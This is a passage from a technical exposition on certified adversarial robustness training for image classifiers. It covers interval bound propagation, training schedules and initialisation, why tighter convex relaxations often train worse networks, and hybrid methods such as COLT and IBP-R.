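Training can lower L_cert by raising the centre of a margin's interval or by narrowing the interval. Narrowing it requires weights with smaller absolute values, which also narrow the hidden neurons' intervals. This stabilises ReLUs even though the loss has no term for stability.

The two-input network shows this if one of its weights can vary. Let

m(x) = ReLU(x₁ + w·x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − w·x₂) − 0.5,

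where w was 1 until now. At (1, 0), each pre-activation has centre 1 and radius ε(1 + w). While both ReLUs are stable, the interval bound on the margin is 1.5 − 2ε(1 + w). At ε = 0.4, lowering w from 1 to 0 raises the bound from −0.1 to 0.7. The true minimum is 0.7 for any w from 0 to 1, so the network has not become more robust at this input, only easier to certify. At ε = 0.7, both ReLUs are unstable for w = 1 but become stable once w drops below 0.43. The network pays for this with flexibility, since at w = 0 it ignores x₂ altogether.

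Real networks change in the same way. In the CIFAR-10 networks that Shi, Wang and colleagues trained at 8/255 in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021), only 2 to 3% of ReLUs were still unstable. They also cite an earlier finding that the RS loss of Xiao and colleagues does not improve certified training, which makes sense if so few unstable ReLUs are left to remove.

Training also makes the interval bound accurate. Gowal and colleagues compared the share of test images certified by interval bounds with the share certified by an exact solver given up to ten minutes per image. The table converts their error rates to accuracies.

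| Dataset and ε | Certified by intervals | Certified by the exact solver |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.08% | 97.77% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 95.47% | 95.52% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.79% | 91.95% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 84.99% | 85.12% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 60.65% | 62.40% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.12% | 50.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.56% | 32.04% |

The solver's slow proof added much only on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. In most other settings, two passes through the network certified nearly everything the solver could.

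### How training collapses

These results depend on introducing the box gradually. When Gowal and colleagues trained on MNIST at the full radius of 0.4 from the start, the best network reached only 11.35% accuracy. That matches the share of ones in the MNIST test set (1,135 of 10,000 images), so the network probably classified every image as a one.

This can happen in the example with the variable weight. At ε = 0.7 and w = 1, both pre-activations have a lower limit of −0.4, which the ReLUs turn into zero, so the bound on the margin is 0 + 0 − 0.5. Small changes to w or any other weight do not affect this bound, so all their gradients are zero. Only the output bias of −0.5 still affects the bound for this image. Raising it raises the bound, but also raises the score of the same class for every other input.

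If ε grows slowly from zero, both ReLUs are stable at first and the bound rises as w falls. Once w is below 0.43, the gradient no longer vanishes at ε = 0.7, so training can continue.

The intervals in a deep network can be enormous at the start of training, which makes the loss much higher than that of a network with constant output. If the bound on one margin is −1,000, L_cert is about 1,000. A network that gives all ten classes the same score for every image has margins of exactly zero and a loss of log 10, about 2.3. Gradient descent can therefore greatly reduce the loss by shrinking the weights until the output hardly depends on the image.

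A milder failure affects single neurons. A ReLU that is inactive everywhere in the box outputs zero, so it adds no width to the next layer's intervals, while one that is always active passes on the full width of its interval. Training can therefore tighten the bounds by making neurons inactive. A neuron that is inactive for every image is dead, meaning it contributes nothing to the output and receives no gradient that could revive it.

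Training can also stall. In *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2020), Morawiecki, Spurek and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network at ε = 4/255 with the original schedule for increasing ε. The clean error fell quickly to about 20%, but for more than 100 epochs interval bounds could not certify any image.

### Schedules for the radius and the loss

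To keep training from collapsing, Gowal and colleagues divided it into three phases. During warm-up, the network trains on the clean loss alone. During ramp-up, ε rises linearly from zero to its final value, while κ falls from 1 to either 0 or ½. In the final phase, both stay fixed. The transition from warm-up to ramp-up is smooth because at ε = 0 the box contains only the image, so L_cert equals L_clean.

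Raising ε slowly keeps the intervals narrow enough for L_cert to have a useful gradient. The clean loss supplies a gradient even where L_cert has none. It also discourages a constant output, because a network that distinguishes the classes can reach a clean loss far below 2.3.

On MNIST, 100 epochs were enough, including about 3 of warm-up and 17 of ramp-up. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues trained for 3,200 epochs, including about 160 of warm-up and 1,600 of ramp-up. A 350-epoch run with much smaller batches certified 28.30% of images at 8/255, compared with 32.04% for the long run.

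They also found that a network often generalises better if the final training radius is larger than the test radius. For MNIST, they used the networks trained at ε = 0.4 when testing at 0.2 and 0.3, and for CIFAR-10 they trained with a radius 10% larger than the test radius. Later researchers mostly replaced the linear ramp with a smoother one, in which ε grows exponentially for the first quarter of ramp-up and linearly after that. This keeps ε small for longer at the start, when training is least stable.

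### An initialisation that keeps interval widths constant

Gowal and colleagues said they scheduled ε so carefully mainly because intervals grow in larger networks. Shi and colleagues traced part of this growth to the random initial weights. The usual rules for choosing these weights were designed for ordinary training, and they keep the size of the signals constant from layer to layer but not the width of the intervals.

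We can calculate the growth per layer for a network in which each neuron has n inputs, all biases are zero, and the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

First, a ReLU halves the average width. Take a pre-activation interval with centre c and width Δ. Because the weights are symmetric around zero, the centre −c is just as likely. The output widths for the two centres add up to

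[ReLU(c + Δ/2) − ReLU(c − Δ/2)] + [ReLU(−c + Δ/2) − ReLU(−c − Δ/2)] = Δ,

since ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a for every number a. The average is therefore Δ/2. In the simplest case, one neuron of the pair is active and passes on the whole width, and the other is inactive and passes on nothing.

Next, the affine layer multiplies each of the n incoming widths by the absolute value of a weight and adds them up. The average absolute value of a normal variable is σ√(2/π), so each layer multiplies the average width by

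n · σ√(2/π) · ½.

This factor equals 1 if

σ = √(2π)/n.

Kaiming initialisation, a common choice for ReLU networks, sets σ = √(2/n), which gives a growth factor of √(n/π). A convolution with 3×3 filters on 64 channels has n = 576, so its intervals become about 13.5 times as wide. Shi and colleagues measured a factor of 13.54 for this case, averaged over 100 random draws. Xavier initialisation, the other rule in the table, draws smaller weights and was the default in their baseline.

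| Initialisation | n = 27 | n = 576 | n = 1,152 | n = 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier (uniform) | 1.30 | 6.00 | 8.48 | 45.25 |
| Kaiming (normal) | 2.93 | 13.54 | 19.15 | 102.13 |
| σ = √(2π)/n | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Their standard network has seven layers. The five after the first have n = 576, 576, 1,152, 1,152 and 32,768. Multiplying the factors for these five layers shows that the intervals become about 117,000 times wider with Xavier initialisation and almost seven million times wider with Kaiming.

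In a residual network, a shortcut adds a layer's input to its output. The widths of their intervals also add, so the width doubles even with the new σ. Shi and colleagues suggest halving the weights that follow each shortcut.

The new rule shrinks the ordinary signals along with the intervals, because for n = 576 it makes the weights 13.5 times smaller than Kaiming initialisation does. The typical size of a signal changes by a factor of σ√(n/2) per layer, so the width of an interval relative to the signal still grows by a factor of √(n/π) per layer, whatever σ is. The initialisation prevents enormous bounds and losses, but the bounds are as loose as before relative to the signal. Shi and colleagues suspect that the weaker signals can harm the early phase of training, when ε is small and certified training is close to ordinary training.

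### Batch normalisation and inactive neurons

A batch normalisation layer subtracts the batch mean from each pre-activation, divides the result by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. In certified training, the mean and standard deviation usually come from the unaltered images, and the layer applies the same operation to both ends of each interval. Subtracting the mean moves the intervals towards zero, so fewer of them lie entirely on the inactive side of the ReLU.

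Earlier certified networks used batch normalisation in only some layers or not at all. Shi and colleagues added it after every layer except the output, then tested the two steps of batch normalisation separately on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In the table, a ReLU is "active" or "inactive" only if it stays that way across the whole box around an image.

| Batch normalisation | Active | Inactive | Clean | Certified |
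|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 90.6% | 42.64% | 30.09% |
| Subtracting the mean only | 13.5% | 84.7% | 44.64% | 31.93% |
| Dividing by the deviation only | 16.9% | 80.4% | 45.59% | 32.22% |
| Both | 21.3% | 75.9% | 48.28% | 34.42% |

Not all inactive neurons are dead, because a neuron that is inactive around one image may be active around another. Still, accuracy rose with the share of active neurons in every row. Shi and colleagues conjecture that dividing by the deviation helps because it makes optimisation easier, so that training relies less on switching neurons off.

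Dividing by the deviation also restores the signals that the new initialisation had shrunk and widens the intervals again. In the first epoch, the new initialisation still kept the last layer's intervals narrower, at about e^11.6 times the input's width, compared with e^16.3 without it. A few epochs later, the figures were e^11.2 and e^11.9. The early advantage may arise because training steps of a given size change small weights by a larger proportion.

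### Penalising wide intervals directly

Morawiecki and colleagues had already tried a simpler way to control the intervals. They added the size of each layer's interval vector to the loss:

κ·L_clean + (1 − κ)·L_cert + sum over layers k of ‖u_k − l_k‖₂,

where l_k and u_k contain the lower and upper limits of layer k. Each layer then has its own term in the loss, instead of depending on a gradient that has to travel back from the output. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the share of certified images after 100 epochs was more than 20 percentage points higher than with the plain loss, at a similar clean accuracy. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, a small network still learned when ε rose 2.5 times faster than in the original schedule, whereas plain interval training failed to converge. These comparisons mostly show that training became faster and more stable, and not that the final networks were better.

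Shi and colleagues used two penalties, and only during ramp-up. The first one limits how much the intervals widen. Let D₀ be the average width of the input intervals and Dᵢ the average width in hidden layer i. The penalty for each layer is proportional to

max(0, τ − D₀/Dᵢ),

with a tolerance τ of 0.5. It is zero as long as the layer's intervals are at most twice as wide as the input's. For extremely wide intervals the penalty is almost constant, because D₀/Dᵢ is close to zero, so it gives little gradient where the problem is worst. This may be one reason to combine it with an initialisation that avoids such widths. Batch normalisation also matters here, because without it training could satisfy the penalty by making all the signals small.

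The second penalty balances active and inactive neurons. For each layer, α is the sum of the interval centres of the active neurons, divided by the corresponding sum for the inactive neurons with its sign reversed. The penalty is proportional to

max(0, τ − min(α, 1/α)),

so it applies only if one group's total is more than twice the other's. A second term of the same form compares how much the two groups contribute to the layer's variance.

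The total loss during ramp-up is L_cert plus λ times the two penalties. The weight λ starts at 0.5 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and falls to zero as ε reaches its final value, so the last phase of training uses only L_cert.

### What the shorter schedules achieved

With these changes, Shi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs: one of warm-up, 80 of ramp-up and 79 at the full radius. At a radius of 8/255, their best run certified 34.97% of images by intervals alone, with a clean accuracy of 48.94%. Gowal and colleagues had certified 31.56% the same way after 3,200 epochs. CROWN-IBP, which adds tighter bounds during ramp-up, had achieved the best earlier result with a comparable architecture, 33.38% after 2,000 epochs. Shi and colleagues' training took about 2.6 hours on one GPU, while the two earlier methods needed roughly 45 and 58 GPU-hours.

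On TinyImageNet at ε = 1/255, training for 80 epochs was enough to certify 17.6% of images, compared with 15.9% after 800 epochs in earlier work. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, the best run certified 89.2% of images after 70 epochs.

The next table shows how much each measure contributed on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over five runs of 160 epochs. The standard deviation of certified accuracy was between 0.2 and 0.4 points.

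| Measures | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.92% | 30.57% |
| Batch normalisation after convolutions only | 42.79% | 30.79% |
| Batch normalisation after every hidden layer | 46.20% | 32.99% |
| The same, with the new initialisation | 45.41% | 32.37% |
| The same, with both penalties but not the initialisation | 47.55% | 33.66% |
| All measures | 48.28% | 34.42% |

Full batch normalisation accounts for more than half of the gain. With it, plain interval training for 160 epochs reached higher certified accuracy than Gowal and colleagues' much longer run. The initialisation alone did not help in this test and may have hurt slightly, but together with the penalties it added about 0.8 points. Shi and colleagues found the initialisation more useful in a deeper network on TinyImageNet, where the intervals grow faster.

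### Longer warm-up and the return of κ

The initialisation, full batch normalisation and penalties from the 2021 recipe have since become standard. The recipe also used at most one warm-up epoch and then left out the clean loss by setting κ to zero. This became standard too, but Kaulen and colleagues found in 2026 that it had reduced accuracy.

They used an automatic search to tune these settings together: the number of warm-up epochs (up to five), the length of ramp-up (from ten epochs to three quarters of training), κ at the start and end of ramp-up, the training radius, the learning rate and the penalty weights. They then estimated how much of the variation in accuracy each setting explained. For plain interval training, κ was among the most important settings on every benchmark. Good configurations often used larger κ and longer warm-up and ramp-up than earlier work.

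The table compares the figures they list for Shi and colleagues with those for one of their own networks. All the networks use plain interval training and the same seven-layer architecture. The TinyImageNet figures differ slightly from the one given above.

| Setting | Shi and colleagues, clean | Certified | Kaulen and colleagues, clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.67% | 93.10% | 98.55% | 93.89% |
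| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.84% | 52.85% | 71.40% | 55.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.94% | 34.97% | 52.59% | 35.09% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.92% | 17.87% | 34.24% | 20.79% |

The schedule does not explain all of these gains. Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings on the test images, which is common in this field but, as they show, inflates the results. They also trained for 260 epochs instead of 160 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and for 160 instead of 80 on TinyImageNet. They measured certified accuracy with a complete verifier, whereas Shi and colleagues used intervals. But the verifier cannot explain the gains in clean accuracy, which are the largest in the table.

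Three of their configurations for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 show the effect of κ. The search sets the final κ as a fraction of the initial one, and the values below are correct only if the published end values are these fractions.

| κ at the start | κ at the end | Ramp-up | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.89 | 89 epochs | 75.26% | 54.29% |
| 0.77 | 0.51 | 67 epochs | 71.40% | 55.54% |
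| 0.26 | 0.18 | 75 epochs | 69.18% | 55.99% |

In the first configuration, the clean loss has almost 90% of the weight even at the end of training, yet the verifier still certifies more than half of the images. The ramp-up phases are about as long as the 80 epochs Shi and colleagues used, so the improvement on this benchmark is probably due more to κ than to a slower increase in ε.

The best schedule also depends on the method and the dataset. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues attribute better results to a longer warm-up (four or five epochs in the configurations they list). For SABR, another method that combines attacks with interval bounds, a longer ramp-up helped on CIFAR-10, but a shorter one worked better on TinyImageNet.

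## Why tighter bounds often train worse networks

Linear relaxation proves much more about a normally trained network than interval bounds do, and it brings the certified loss closer to the true worst-case loss. Yet in most comparisons, training with linear relaxation has produced worse networks than training with intervals. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues documented this in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021). On a small, normally trained MNIST network, the linear relaxation CROWN certified about 48% of images on average over radii up to 0.07, and intervals about 10%. But when they trained the same architecture on each bound at ε = 0.3, intervals certified 86.8% of images and CROWN 70.2%.

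### Training on linear relaxations

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, enclose all the outputs a network can produce on the box in a convex region. Their bound starts from the linear program of the triangle relaxation, which is too slow to solve for every training image. They therefore use its dual, a second optimisation problem in which every admissible solution gives a valid bound on the margin, so a good guess is enough. For a pre-activation z between l < 0 and u > 0, the result is the same as enclosing the ReLU's output h between two parallel lines:

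λz ≤ h ≤ λ(z − l),  λ = u/(u − l).

CROWN keeps the upper line and uses whichever lower line encloses the smaller area. This is h ≥ z if u is larger than −l, and h ≥ 0 otherwise.

Both methods compute bounds on the hidden neurons with a separate backward pass from each layer, so the computation grows with the square of the depth. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that training on linear relaxations can take hundreds of times as long as ordinary training.

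CROWN-IBP takes its bounds on the hidden layers from intervals and runs a single CROWN pass back from the output, so its computation grows only in proportion to depth. On a small MNIST network, Wong and Kolter's method took eight times as long and used four times as much memory, even with an approximation that speeds it up. The CROWN pass still has to bound one margin per wrong class, which a later refinement, loss fusion, avoids by bounding the loss directly.

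CROWN-IBP combines two lower bounds on each margin,

q = (1 − β)·q_interval + β·q_CROWN,

and puts q into the certified loss from the previous section. An average of two valid lower bounds is itself valid. In the usual schedule β falls from 1 to 0 while ε grows, so the last phase is plain interval training. In 2019 this beat plain interval training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with a certified accuracy of 53.97% against 44.12%, and on MNIST at ε = 0.4, with 87.94% against 84.99%.

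### How consistent the paradox is

Jovanović and colleagues trained each network with a single relaxation, fixing β at 1 for CROWN-IBP, and certified it with the same one. They measured each relaxation's tightness on a normally trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. The table gives their results for the small convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.3. hBox works like the improved intervals of Xiao and colleagues, in which terms from stable ReLUs can cancel.

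| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Training with interval bounds also did better in four of five further settings on MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. In the fifth, a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, CROWN-IBP did better by 0.7 points. All these tests used large radii, 0.3 or 8/255.

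hBox is the most puzzling case, because its bounds are never looser than intervals. Whatever weights interval training finds, hBox certifies at least as many images on them. With a perfect optimiser, training on hBox could therefore never give lower certified accuracy on the images it optimises. Since it did worse in practice, Jovanović and colleagues looked for the cause in the optimisation.

### Jumps and curves in the bound

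They found two properties that make a bound hard to optimise. A network with one weight w shows both. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and its output is ReLU(x + w) + 1. For w between −1 and 1 the ReLU is unstable, with l = w − 1 and u = w + 1, and the true minimum output is 1. The lower bounds are:

| w | True minimum | Intervals | CROWN | Wong and Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
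| −0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.505 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

CROWN's bound drops from 1 to 0 as w passes zero, because CROWN switches its lower line from h ≥ 0 to h ≥ z. At w = 0.1 the gradient points towards a larger w and doesn't reflect the bound of 1 just below zero. In a real network such a jump can occur at every unstable ReLU. With hBox, the bound jumps elsewhere. For example, if the output is the difference of two identical neurons ReLU(x + w), the lower bound falls towards −2 as w approaches 1, then jumps to 0 once both neurons are stable and cancel.

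Wong and Kolter's bound never jumps, but it is curved. In the example it equals (w² + 1)/2 between −1 and 1, because the slope λ itself depends on w and multiplies another term that does. Further layers multiply such terms again. Jovanović and colleagues shifted the first layer's weights by a step δ and wrote the output bounds as ratios of polynomials in δ. They call the highest possible degree the sensitivity of the relaxation. For a network with n affine layers of M neurons each, it is at most

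2 · 3ⁿ⁻² · Mⁿ⁻¹

for CROWN and for Wong and Kolter's bound. Three layers of 100 neurons already allow a degree of 60,000. Interval bounds and hBox have degree 1, so between their kinks (and hBox's jumps) they are straight lines. A high degree allows many local optima where gradient descent can get stuck, although the formula is a worst case and real losses may be much simpler.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) give a related explanation in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*. They argue that tightness determines how good the optimisation problem is, while smoothness determines how well training can solve it. They found that the loss varies less along the path that training takes with intervals than with tighter bounds. Their own method, which combines tight bounds with a loss about as smooth as the interval loss, did best of the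 four they compared. Jovanović and colleagues object that the theory behind this explanation assumes a loss without jumps, which excludes CROWN, CROWN-IBP and hBox.

### How well the experiments support this

On a normally trained MNIST network, changing the first layer's weights made the bounds from hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP jump, most often with CROWN. The interval bound and Wong and Kolter's bound changed continuously, as the theory predicts. But the training results are not enough to determine which property harmed training. Among the five relaxations, only intervals have neither jumps nor high sensitivity, so any other advantage unique to intervals would explain the results just as well.

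A more controlled test compared deliberately loosened intervals. One version widened every pre-activation interval by a constant at both ends, which keeps the bound continuous. Another widened the intervals by varying amounts up to that constant, which makes the bound tighter but causes it to jump as the weights change. With a constant of 2, the continuous version certified 73.4% of MNIST images on average over four runs, while the version with few jumps certified 78.3%. With 100 times as many jumps the figure fell to 68.0%, with 300 times to 24.9%, and with 1,000 times to 11.3%, the level of a network that always gives the same answer. Many jumps can therefore ruin training, but a few do less harm than a looser bound.

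Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the relaxations, but no variant beat intervals. Always using h ≥ z stops CROWN from switching lines at w = 0, but its bounds then jump where a neuron becomes inactive. Extending h ≥ z to inactive neurons removes that jump but makes the bounds much looser. Both variants trained worse than the original CROWN.

### Training makes intervals tight

The tightness scores above come from a network trained without any bound, and training on a bound changes the network. Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer MNIST network on intervals at ε = 0.3 and then certified it in three ways. Intervals, which are usually considered loose, certified 89.32% of images, while CROWN certified 34.74% and Wong and Kolter's bound only 2.23%. As the one-weight example shows, CROWN can give worse bounds than intervals because its line h ≥ z lets the ReLU's output go below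 zero, which intervals never allow.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, studied this effect with a ratio they call propagation tightness:

τ = width of the smallest box that contains all outputs / width of the interval box.

The interval bounds are exact at τ = 1 and almost useless when τ is near zero. For two affine layers with no ReLU between them, the exact width is proportional to |W₂W₁|, and terms of opposite sign can cancel when the matrices are multiplied. The interval width is proportional to |W₂||W₁|, which rules out this cancellation because the absolute values are taken before multiplying.

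When both neurons are active in the previous section's two-input network with variable weight w, the output's true radius is 2ε and its interval radius is 2ε(1 + w), so τ = 1/(1 + w). Lowering w from 1 to 0 raises τ from 0.5 to 1.

Intervals are exact only if no terms cancel, so all paths from a given input to a given output must have the same sign. The sign of a path is the sign of the product of its weights. This restriction is severe. If no weight is zero, a two-layer linear network that meets it cannot output both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, because for any two inputs and two outputs, the signs of three entries in the product matrix determine the sign of the fourth. In a 10-by-10 product matrix, one can choose only 19 of the 100 signs freely.

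Random weights are far from this condition. A sum of d random terms with mixed signs grows like √d, but the sum of their absolute values grows like d, so τ is proportional to 1/√d in a hidden layer of width d. At width 500, τ is about 0.056. τ also falls exponentially with depth, and rescaling the initial weights does not change it. Mao and colleagues prove that the part of the interval loss due to the box pushes τ up, for linear networks and under several assumptions. For ReLU networks, they measure τ in a very small box around each image, where no ReLU switches. On a small MNIST network, this measurement differed from the exact value by at most 0.5% at radii up to the training radius.

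The next table gives τ for a four-layer CIFAR-10 network under several training methods. COLT attacks the network inside a relaxation and uses no interval bounds. IBP-R adds interval bounds as a weak penalty, and SABR uses them on a small box around an adversarial example. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from their original publications, so their tuning may differ.

| Training | τ at 2/255 | Clean | Certified | τ at 8/255 | Clean | Certified |
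|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | – | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| Intervals | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

Clean accuracy falls as τ rises at both radii. At 2/255, the method with the best certified accuracy had a τ of only 0.033, so a network does not need tight interval bounds for a stronger verifier to certify it. At 8/255, the two methods with τ near 1 had the highest certified accuracy. This suggests that the restriction imposed by interval training is worthwhile mainly at large radii.

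The effect of architecture is consistent with this. In interval training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the share of training images certified peaked at seven layers and fell in deeper networks, whose τ was higher. Widening the seven-layer network kept helping, with diminishing returns, while τ fell slowly. On test images, doubling the width raised certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18% with interval training and from 60.87% to 62.03% with IBP-R. In the figures Mao and colleagues report for interval training at 8/255, certified accuracy fell slightly, from 34.17% to 33.98%, although they say that width helped in every setting.

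### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and curvature are what spoils training on tight bounds, removing them should help. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by replacing the loss at weights θ with its average over randomly perturbed weights:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + noise), with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.

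The smoothed loss provably has no jumps and has derivatives of every order, as long as the original loss does not grow too fast. The noise has to be the right size. In one test with CROWN, σ = 0.000001 left a poor local minimum in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 made the loss almost flat.

They estimate the gradient of the smoothed loss in two ways. PGPE, a method from reinforcement learning, evaluates the loss at pairs of points θ + e and θ − e and moves the weights in directions that lower the loss. It doesn't need the bound's gradient, so it works even with non-differentiable bounds. Randomised gradient smoothing (RGS) averages the ordinary gradient at a few perturbed points, two in their experiments, and is up to 40 times faster.

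The table shows certified accuracy for PGPE on a three-layer network with 5,000 to 7,000 parameters. A complete verifier checked all the networks. Balauca and colleagues call CROWN's relaxation DeepPoly, and the two are mathematically the same.

| Setting | Intervals, ordinary | Intervals, PGPE | CROWN, ordinary | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
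| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 74.00% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 34.09% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 21.75% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

With PGPE, CROWN did better than interval bounds in every setting, but at the two large radii ordinary interval training was the best of all four. The comparison may also be unfair to interval bounds, because the PGPE runs started from a PGD-trained network, on which these bounds tend to be extremely loose, and at the small radii they used the full ε from the start. The ordinary runs started from Shi and colleagues' interval initialisation and raised ε gradually. PGPE also changed the starting network little. In a separate MNIST test, certified accuracy was 94.02% before PGPE and between 94.07% and 94.50% afterwards, and the runs took 88 to 1,192 GPU-hours.

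RGS made it possible to train a five-layer CIFAR-10 network with 281,000 parameters. The table includes MTL-IBP for comparison.

| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 54.92% | 45.36% | 41.05% | 29.12% |
| CROWN, ordinary | 65.43% | 53.16% | – | – |
| CROWN, RGS | 67.88% | 54.91% | 40.10% | 25.25% |
| MTL-IBP | 67.03% | 53.81% | 44.53% | 29.62% |

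At 2/255, the paradox does not appear even without smoothing. Ordinary training with CROWN gave a certified accuracy almost eight points higher than training with intervals, and RGS added less than two more. At 8/255, CROWN with RGS did worse than intervals. When it started from an interval-trained network, it reached 29.25%, just above that network's own result.

These results give only limited support to the idea that tighter bounds train worse networks because the loss jumps. Averaging gradients cannot detect a jump, because the gradients on either side contain no information about it, and Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS need not follow the smoothed loss where the original loss jumps. The gains from RGS may come from smoothing curvature or from the noise.

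RGS training on the five-layer CIFAR-10 network took 2.2 GPU-hours per epoch, or about 350 for the full 160 epochs, compared with one hour for intervals and just over three for MTL-IBP. On the standard seven-layer network, training with full CROWN bounds took too much computation to be feasible.

### How much of the puzzle was tuning

CROWN-IBP needs little enough compute to be used on the seven-layer network, and in 2026 Kaulen and colleagues tuned it with the same automatic search and number of trials as they used for plain interval training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it reached a clean accuracy of 76.78% and a certified accuracy of 59.86%. The 2019 figures were 71.52% and 53.97%, so both rose by five to six points.

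Tuning explains only part of this, because the 2019 network had a different architecture and lacked later improvements to initialisation and batch normalisation. But when Kaulen and colleagues retrained an earlier CROWN-IBP configuration with their own code, it reached only 67.26% clean accuracy, more than nine points below their tuned network. The settings therefore mattered a great deal, and the weight κ on the clean loss was among the most important, as it was for intervals.

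The table compares tuned networks from both methods, chosen for similar clean accuracy where their published figures allow it.

| Setting | Intervals, clean | Certified | CROWN-IBP, clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 71.40% | 55.54% | 76.78% | 59.86% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 52.59% | 35.09% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 32.12% | 21.60% | 32.38% | 20.71% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.52% | 94.00% | 97.94% | 93.25% |

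At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the method with the tighter bound does clearly better on both measures. The best setting found by the search also kept β high to the end of training, so the linear relaxation helped beyond stabilising the early phase. At 8/255 the best final β was close to zero, which amounts to plain interval training. Tuning on the test images inflates the figures for both methods but should not favour either one much.

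Poor tuning can therefore explain much of the paradox at 2/255, but not at large radii, where intervals keep a small lead after equal tuning. The 10-to-17-point gaps that Jovanović and colleagues found between intervals and most tighter relaxations on MNIST have not been retested in this way, because CROWN-IBP still takes its hidden-layer limits from intervals and nobody has tuned full CROWN training as thoroughly. Intervals also lead slightly on TinyImageNet at 1/255, so radius alone does not determine which method does better. The evidence on TinyImageNet is mixed, though, because Mao and colleagues had found CROWN-IBP ahead in CTBENCH, with 22.14% certified against 19.82%.

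At a radius of 2/255, tighter relaxations no longer consistently train worse than intervals, although Melis and colleagues still wrote in 2026 that they do. Balauca and colleagues suspect that many more neurons become unstable at large radii, so that a network needs strong regularisation before any verifier can finish. Intervals provide that regularisation because they are loose, and tighter bounds provide less of it.

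## Combining attacks with bounds in one training loss

Training with interval bounds makes a network easy to certify because the bounds are loose, but this looseness also restricts the network more than a proof requires. Since about 2020, many researchers have tried to reduce this restriction by combining interval bounds with attacks. The loss at the attack point, L_adv, is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the interval loss, L_cert, is an upper bound.

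A loss between the attack loss and the bound-based loss can be closer to the worst case than either, but it is no longer an upper bound. The true worst-case loss may be large even when this loss is small, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust on any image. Researchers accept this because a complete verifier supplies the proof after training. The training loss only has to produce a network that is robust and simple enough for branch and bound to finish.

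### Attacks inside the network and a penalty on area

COLT, which Balunović and Vechev introduced in 2020, moves the attack from the input to the hidden layers. It starts with ordinary adversarial training and then works through the network in stages:

1. Enclose everything that the first k layers can output for the box in a convex region, using linear relaxation.
2. Run PGD inside this region to find the point with the highest loss.
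3. Train the later layers on that point and keep the first k layers fixed.
4. Increase k by one and repeat.

The region contains every hidden state that a real perturbation can cause, and some that no real perturbation can. The later layers therefore also learn to withstand these spurious states, which stop a verifier with the same relaxation from finishing a proof. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) lists about 39 hours for COLT's staged training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with five for its own methods, though on different hardware.

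Several of the same researchers had proposed IBP regularisation (IBP-R) in 2022. It attacks the input as usual and adds a penalty, which *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* writes as

L_adv + λ·A,

where A measures the area of the relaxations around the network's ReLUs. For the triangle from the first section, with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the area is −l·u/2, and a stable ReLU adds nothing. Unlike the RS loss, the area keeps a useful gradient for very unstable neurons. At u = 5 and l = −5, it still grows by 2.5 for each unit added to u.

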